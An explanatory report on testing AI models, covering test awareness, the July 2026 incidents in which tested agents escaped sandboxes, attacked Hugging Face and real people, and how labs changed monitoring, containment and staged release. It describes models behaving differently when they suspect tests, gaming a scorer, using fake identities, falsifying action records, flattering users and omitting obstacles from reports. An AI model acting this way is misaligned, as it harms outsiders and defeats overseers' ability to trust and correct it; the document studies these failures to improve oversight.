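Li and colleagues compared 12 models on 746 transcripts and scored each by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models by up to 0.08, so a low score may only mean that the questions were poorly worded.

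### Suspicion in a robot's controller

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models behave as safely when controlling a robot as they do in conversation. Each of the 11 tasks combines an innocent instruction with a hidden hazard. In one, an operator asks the robot to refrigerate everything that needs to stay cold, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. Alt presented each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm.

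Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The three open-weight models accounted for all of the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, so a chat test would have greatly understated how often it acts unsafely when controlling a robot.

In early versions of the test, models that faced a hazard immediately often expressed suspicion that they were being tested. Alt therefore put one or two harmless jobs before each hazardous one. DeepSeek still expressed suspicion in some episodes, and it acted unsafely in 24% of those, compared with 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they expressed suspicion. Alt concludes that if this pattern holds more generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in use.

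I think the comparison is weaker than it looks. Across the models whose reasoning Alt could read, suspicion appeared in 19% of single-answer episodes but only 6% of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step. Single-answer episodes were also much safer, so the suspicious group could be safer simply because it contains a larger share of them.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Four of the six settings ask for a single answer, so each model has 440 single-answer episodes and 220 step-by-step ones. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 15% of the single-answer episodes and 75% of the step-by-step ones, whether or not it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 30% of the single-answer episodes and 10% of the step-by-step ones. It would then act unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspects a test and 38% of the others. This is almost exactly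 DeepSeek's gap, even though suspicion has no effect in the example. A fair analysis would have to compare episodes within each setting.

A model can also recognise a test and still not know what the tester wants. In one episode, DeepSeek noted that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas. It also noted that it was probably in a simulated test, where refusing might be correct. It then guessed that the test required mixing the liquids, and it poured them.

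### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models being tested took harmful action against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, though the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

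In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

The test itself was part of the explanation. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. But models also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not explicitly forbidden the models to deceive people online, because the need for such instructions had not been clear.

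During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In August, AISI could not say to what extent the model had believed the situation was fictional. A clearer test might have prevented the attack if the model had honestly mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, but would not have helped if the claim was only an excuse.

### Replaying the attack with different evidence

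AISI tried to separate these explanations in an investigation published in November. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the text with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Without internet access, Mythos 5 either continued the task, with another AI model inventing the replies from its tools, or answered direct questions about the maintainer.

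With about four additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person more than half the time. When it continued the task instead, it kept attacking, including in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. By the 3/*n* rule, its chance of stopping on any one of those runs was probably below 12%.

If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have made attacks less common. The results are strong evidence that showing Mythos 5 what was real made little difference to what it did. An instruction worked much better, and when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. That is still alarming given an explicit prohibition, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

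Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it reasoned that the maintainer couldn't be real because no proper exercise would involve attacking a real stranger. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

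They call this motivated reasoning. The errors they observed all favoured letting the task continue. The term can also suggest a human wish to believe something, which their data can't establish.

Anthropic reached a similar view of separate incidents in its own testing. It first said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, but later withdrew that explanation because it relied too heavily on the model's own statements. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the original task, without the rest of the history, the copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.

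Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in replays where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. For some of them, though, the gap almost disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it too often recognised the replay as a simulation.

The investigation has other limits. AISI was examining a failure in its own test, although it shared the transcripts with METR, an outside evaluator, for independent review. AISI also relied on the models' written reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify.

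### One hundred simulated scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each model on every one, usually several times. They counted how often a model took the final unsanctioned step of trying to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

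| Model | Reached the final step | Called its tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Astra's 32% may overestimate what it would do in real use, because the model had correctly worked out that its actions had no effect. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, even though they were simulated.

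The improvement from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models has the opposite problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing that they are being tested.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because it reasoned that going further would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 usually cited practical obstacles, so it might have continued if the attack had been easier. Opus 4.8's score of 8% is probably an underestimate, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

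Anthropic built its own simulated version and got much higher rates. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Both laboratories found Mythos 5 clearly the worst of the Claude models. But their rates for Mythos 5.1 were 0.3% and 33%, so one such figure is weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave in use.

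### Making tests more realistic

The obvious response is to build tests that models can't recognise. In September, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In both, one AI model plays the users and tools that the tested model interacts with.

In critique refinement, the simulating model drafts its next message and a copy of the tested model explains what looks artificial about it. The simulating model then revises the draft, and the copy chooses the more convincing version. The researchers ran this process four times in parallel and kept the best result. Their other method placed the tested model inside the software that programmers use to run it, so its instructions and tools matched the real ones.

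They measured realism by showing the tested model a simulated and a real transcript and asking which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulation half the time. Critique refinement gave these results:

| Tested model | Simulation chosen before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
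| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Every model improved, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the simulation more than 90% of the time. The real programming software raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% on coding tasks, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%.

Making the scenarios more realistic also changed what the tests measured, because they drifted away from the conduct the testers had set out to provoke. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic versions, which removed the blunt, melodramatic situations that had prompted its worst actions, while Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse because it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. A crude test could therefore exaggerate the faults of one model and miss those of another.

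When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer, repeated attempts to provoke bad conduct, they found more of it, but in less realistic conversations. Developers probably need both this kind of test and the more realistic kind.

### Replaying real data

Testers can also start from real records. OpenAI does this by replaying past conversations, and its simulated conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did. This is the best way to test everyday behaviour, but past records are unlikely to contain anything like the July attack.

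Replays may also carry traces of the model that wrote the original replies. Li and colleagues found that every model they tried judged transcripts from Claude models to be more like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the new model's own did not remove the difference. A new model might therefore find a replay more or less suspicious than its own conversations, depending on which model wrote the original replies.

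Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also try adjusting it so that the model behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. Testers of a new frontier model, however, don't have those researchers' advantage of knowing what was trained into it.

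### Counting bad conduct anyway

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The natural objection is that harming an imaginary person harms nobody. People crash planes in video games without being dangerous pilots, and a model in a hacking exercise is expected to attack things.

The July incident is the main answer to this objection, because Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking a real person. Models also make this claim in ordinary work. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal use of one model. A model that behaves safely only when it judges its surroundings to be real can behave unsafely when it mistakes a real situation for a test.

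Bad conduct should therefore carry more weight than good conduct. If a safe model would take a forbidden step in 20% of the runs where it suspects a simulation, and a dangerous model would in 60%, then seeing that step triples the odds that the model is dangerous. If the dangerous model behaves well in 90% of the tests it recognises as checks on its conduct, and the safe model always does, then good behaviour in one of those tests raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only 1.1.

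This cautious approach will sometimes penalise a model that correctly recognised a game. Developers might respond by training models on the scenarios the models failed, which could teach them to behave better or just to recognise that kind of scenario better. To find out which, testers would need new scenarios unlike those used in training.

Judging a model's actions separately from its explanations also helps. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an automated monitor that could read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

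*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a model's conduct because the model seemed to recognise the test. The developer then had to decide whether to release the model without that assessment.

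## Running live trials without causing harm

A model working in the real world has no artificial details to notice, but if it does what the testers fear, it could harm real people. A sealed environment protects outsiders but can give misleading results, because the model may recognise the test or lack something it would have in use. Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for several AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Like AISI, developers switch off many safeguards for these tests.

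### Distance, containment and a way to stop

Physical test sites rely on distance, containment and a way to stop the test. Crews clear the area around an explosion because blast weakens with distance. American weapons scientists compress plutonium in underground chambers. At a rocket range, a safety officer can destroy a rocket that leaves its planned corridor. Choosing a safe distance or a strong enough chamber requires a good estimate of the energy released, which Castle Bravo's planners didn't have.

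A model with an internet connection can reach a computer in another country as easily as one next door, so AI testers can't rely on distance for safety. They instead run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which systems it can reach. Engineers can rate a steel chamber for a certain pressure, but no similar rating exists for a sandbox. Hacking tests measure how well a model finds faults in software, and a sandbox is software, so the models that most need containing are also the most likely to get out.

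A live trial of an AI model should be easier to stop than a physical test involving an explosion, which nobody can stop once it starts. A developer can halt thousands of copies of a model within seconds, but someone has to notice the problem first, and halting the model doesn't undo what it has already copied or published.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release.

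OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated its sandbox, which was meant to cut each agent (a running copy of a model) off from the internet and from the other agents. But all of the agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. That service was connected to the internet and had flaws that nobody knew about. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and to get online.

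METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems and copied private data and code. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not join the attack, including some that read the messages and declined.

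The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answers. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents had found the answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

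OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The technical report from OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What people saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
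| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Stopped the tests and traced the break-in to its own agents |

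The 19 July alert came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Investigators made the connection when they found stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI's monitoring had also worked in June, but on-call staff let the run continue. In early July, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used without understanding why they were looking for one, and the agents had found another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

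METR's findings are the best outside evidence about the incident, but they have limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not have OpenAI's response in scope. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause, an investigation that could take weeks or months.

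### An open connection at a shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular operated the test environments.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet was connected. Irregular had also invented a company for the models to attack, without realising that a little-known website already used the name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the imaginary company and attacked the real one, getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the system was real but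 continued.

Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and the software ran on 15 real systems. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, broke into another organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models respond better, but cautioned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

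The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar complains in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic has acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

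Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular, quoted by ComplexDiscovery, traced Meta's incident to the fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. The OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own sandbox. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, though that alone doesn't show that Google's models were involved in similar incidents. An outside tester gives a developer a second opinion, but when several developers use the same one, a single mistake can affect them all, much as one software fault disabled both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

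Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a trial batch of 100 runs would have a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a full set of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of causing at least one incident. Starting with a few runs therefore gives little protection. But the open connection was presumably there in every run of the faulty test, so one attempt to load an outside web page would have exposed it. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandbox had no direct connection to the internet.

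### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began. According to Nolan (2026), it also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its own training for two weeks. OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI then began requiring untrusted code from high-risk work to run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network controls. High-risk agents can't have internet access, although some may use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Even this service needs care, because in May agents had used an earlier version of it to create a repository on Hugging Face's real site.

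Both companies now monitor tests as they run. Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident, so it calibrated the monitors on the same data it used to check them.

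After the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This fixes the mistake of 27 June, when continuing was the default. But at the average rate during the incident, the agents would have posted more than 250 messages and files in 30 minutes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a faster method, in which an automated classifier blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The difficulty is false alarms. Irregular points out that a model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, and most monitoring tools flag those attacks. The monitor therefore has to distinguish targets that belong to the exercise from those that don't.

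Anthropic has also asked outside testers to follow new rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should seal the sandbox by default, verify it before every evaluation, and, under close supervision, have the model itself try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, which might have removed much of the pressure that built up in ExploitGym.

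Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction is still clear, but the claim about access becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as imaginary. AISI's replays support this rule, because an instruction restrained Mythos 5 far better than evidence did.

Both companies resumed work in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed each piece of work before it resumed, and that much of the work on its Astra models was still waiting for safer environments. Anthropic resumed outside hacking tests under the new rules, but some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

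These measures protect outsiders during a test, but don't ensure that it will reveal a dangerous model. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately faulty hacking task with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it gets stuck. The task recreates the conditions of the July incidents without the open connection, but the next failure may occur under conditions that nobody has thought to test.

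OpenAI's later experiments suggest a partial way out of the dilemma. Running ExploitGym with the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers get could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Testers could therefore measure a model's abilities in a sealed environment with the safeguards off, and its behavior in a more open one with the safeguards on. Abilities that depend on the live internet would still be hard to measure safely.

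### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing a model just before public release comes too late. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars, which mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals its developers never intended, even during training. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which requires strict security long before anyone uses the results. It accepts that tests before release are necessary, but wants developers to forecast and test dangerous abilities earlier and to monitor internal use.

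The Hugging Face incident strongly supports METR on the third danger. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. The first note asking other agents for help appeared on 12 May, during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, as saying that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". The incident provides no evidence about theft or misuse by employees.

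However, testing earlier doesn't avoid the dilemma. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of dangerous abilities, the kind METR wants developers to run sooner. An earlier test with the same sandbox could have caused the same harm, so developers need reliable containment and monitoring before they run the first of these tests.

### Internal use as a supervised stage

One reply to METR is that internal use can be a stage of testing, with a small group of users, close monitoring and the power to stop. OpenAI makes this case with the model for long tasks whose internal use it paused after unexpected failures. Staff told the model to post the results of one task only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the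 results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

In another case, the model got past a security scanner in a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and turned the observed failures into new tests.

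Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But the model didn't always repeat its misbehaviour, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards around those same failures, so the replays give little evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new failures. OpenAI then saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of limited use, which is more useful evidence.

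OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The good record covered monitored use by staff, while the break-in came from tests that the reasoning monitors did not cover. Internal use can serve as a supervised stage, but training and testing need supervision too.

The people at risk also differ from those in a drug trial, who volunteer to take the first dose. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Even the harmless GitHub post could not be taken back. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

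## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to small groups first and widens access as results come in, ending with general release. Supervised internal use can be one of the stages. The table shows one possible sequence, which starts before anyone outside the company uses the model.

| Stage | Question | Measurement | Stop if | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
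| Tests on small models | Does the training method cause bad behaviour? | Rate of each behaviour at several sizes | A serious behaviour grows with size | Behaviour that appears only in large models |
| Contained evaluations | What can the model do with its safeguards off? | Success at dangerous tasks, attempts to escape | It escapes, or its abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle | How often it would do this in ordinary use |
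| Deployment simulation | How often will it misbehave in everyday use? | Failures per 100,000 replies | A rate exceeds a limit set beforehand | Very rare failures, new kinds of use |
| Supervised internal use | Does it keep to its instructions on long, real tasks? | Unauthorised actions per task | It takes one serious unauthorised action | What strangers and attackers will try |
| Selected outside users | Do the safeguards work outside the company? | Incidents, successful misuse | Someone gets past the safeguards and the developer can't fix it | How the general public will use it |
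| Small share of traffic | Do failure rates match the forecast? | Rates compared with the forecast and the old model | A rate exceeds the forecast by an agreed factor | Slow harms, attackers who wait |
| General release | Are rare harms appearing? | Monitoring, reports from users | Serious harm occurs | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

The first three stages put few people at risk as long as containment holds. From the fourth stage on, people rely on the model's work, and its mistakes can affect customers and strangers.

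When a developer releases a model to selected users, it knows who they are, and they can describe in detail what went wrong. When it releases the model to a small share of traffic, it should pick those users at random and leave everyone else on the old model. The only systematic difference between the two groups is then the model they use, so if one group has more failures, the model is probably the cause.

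If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the earlier results apply only partly to the new version. Repeating a simulation takes computing time, but repeating several weeks of internal use also delays the release. Developers will be tempted to resume testing at the stage where they stopped instead of repeating the earlier stages, as OceanGate did when it replaced Titan's hull.

### What a clean week shows

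Suppose, for illustration, that a model will handle a billion conversations a day after general release, and its developer is worried about one serious kind of failure. The developer simulates 1.3 million conversations, as many as OpenAI analysed across four models, and finds no such failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is probably below 2.3 per million, which still allows up to 2,300 failures a day.

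OpenAI doesn't expect its deployment simulation method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

Next, the developer gives the model 1% of the traffic, or 10 million conversations a day. A week without a failure lowers the limit to about 43 failures a day after general release:

| Evidence, with no failures | Conversations | Failures a day still possible at full traffic |
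|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.3 million | 2,300 |
| One day at 1% | 10 million | 300 |
| One week at 1% | 70 million | 43 |
| Four weeks at 1% | 280 million | 11 |
| One week at 10% | 700 million | 4 |

The small stage also limits the damage if the model turns out to be bad. At a true failure rate of 2.3 per million, the 1% trial would produce about 23 failures on its first day, while an immediate general release would produce about 2,300.

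The same rule can help the developer decide how fast to widen access. After *n* conversations without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next *N* could be as high as 3*N*/*n*. Going from a week at 1% of traffic to a week at full traffic therefore risks up to about 300 failures, and going to a week at 10% risks up to about 30. That may be acceptable if the failure is a wrong answer about train times. If the failure is useful help with a biological weapon, even one may be too many, and the developer has to rely on contained evaluations and safeguards instead of counting failures among the public.

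These figures assume that the developer detects every failure and that failures are independent. If the developer's monitors catch only one failure in ten, the 43 becomes 430. If failures come in groups of ten, perhaps because the same person keeps running into the same fault, the 43 also becomes about 430. With both problems, it becomes about 4,300.

The third assumption is that people keep using the model in the same way. Users share tricks and connect the model to new software after release, so no simple factor corrects for changes in use. One person who discovers how to cause a failure can make it common within a day.

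### GPT-2 and GPT-4o

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

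Each version served as a scale model of the next, but testing a small version was a weak test of misuse because it might write too badly to fool anyone. OpenAI also published the weights (the model's parameters) each time, so it could not have withdrawn any version. By August, two outside researchers had released their own model, about the same size as OpenAI's largest.

The delay gave researchers nine months to study how to detect machine-written text. But the lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was necessary, because people might have misused GPT-2 very little even if OpenAI had published everything in February.

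In April 2025, OpenAI followed something closer to the sequence in the table for an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It ran its usual tests, asked experts to try the update, and gave it to a small share of users. The scores looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts felt its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

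A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery tends to make users like them more. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for flattery. The experts' doubts were the best warning, but OpenAI had no rule that gave those doubts enough weight to stop the release. Withdrawing the update was fairly easy because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers.

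### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations rather than to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Those organisations could use it to repair their systems before similar models became widely available. A restricted release can therefore be worthwhile even if the developer never widens it, but it provides little evidence about how the public would use the model.

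OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra through more of the sequence. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Before staff could use Astra widely for coding, it had to pass behavioural tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also used a system to monitor every task in which the model used tools and to alert people who could stop the work.

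Outside access began on 3 September. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that the first users were business customers in Daybreak, an OpenAI access programme that includes defensive security work. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. It planned to release the model's advanced hacking abilities more slowly, starting with a small group of testers.

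A stage lasting only a few days can miss failures. If 100 organisations each ran 10,000 conversations a day for three days (invented numbers), they would produce 3 million conversations. Even if none of these failed, the true failure rate could be as high as one per million, or 1,000 failures a day at a billion conversations a day. The organisations would also have had little time to notice faults in the work the model had done for them.

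After release, OpenAI can also stop individual tasks, using a monitor that pauses Astra when it flags possible signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but in other companies' software the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

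Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. An internal result changed the decision before customers could use the model, which is the purpose of a stage. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable models, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

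On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before widening internal use OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Subscribers to four types of paid plan had access from the first day, whereas GPT-6 Astra's rollout had begun with a few outside organisations.

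OpenAI instead restricted one ability. In an internal test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on risky security requests and acknowledged that this would also obstruct some legitimate research. Staging by ability makes sense when the danger comes mainly from one skill, but it depends on the safeguards that separate that skill from the rest.

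The GPT-6.2 release also shows why a stopping condition needs a published limit. The two new models omit obstacles from reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra does. Poor reporting was one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may still report much better than GPT-6.1 did, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the new models met OpenAI's original standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

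### People and harms that a trial can miss

A staged release offers much less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies or make people install a corrected version. The developer could first run the model as an online service for several months, which would reveal many ordinary faults. But this wouldn't show how the model behaves after someone retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the contained evaluations would have to include versions retrained that way. These precautions matter less for a model much weaker than those already available, because it gives people little they can't already get.

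Selected users can also differ greatly from the public. Suppose that a serious failure occurs only in conversations about medicines, which make up 2% of public use but only 0.1% of the trial (these numbers are also invented). A million trial conversations would then include 1,000 about medicines. Even if none of those failed, their failure rate could still be 0.3%, which is 60 failures per million conversations across all public use. A developer who ignored the difference between the two groups would calculate three per million, which is 20 times too low.

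Developers can recruit users from groups that the first trial missed, and the random share of traffic then corrects most of the remaining imbalance. Random selection doesn't help much against attackers, because they may wait for general release or hide their best methods during a trial. A week without incidents among ordinary users therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk from attackers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and looks for suspicious accounts.

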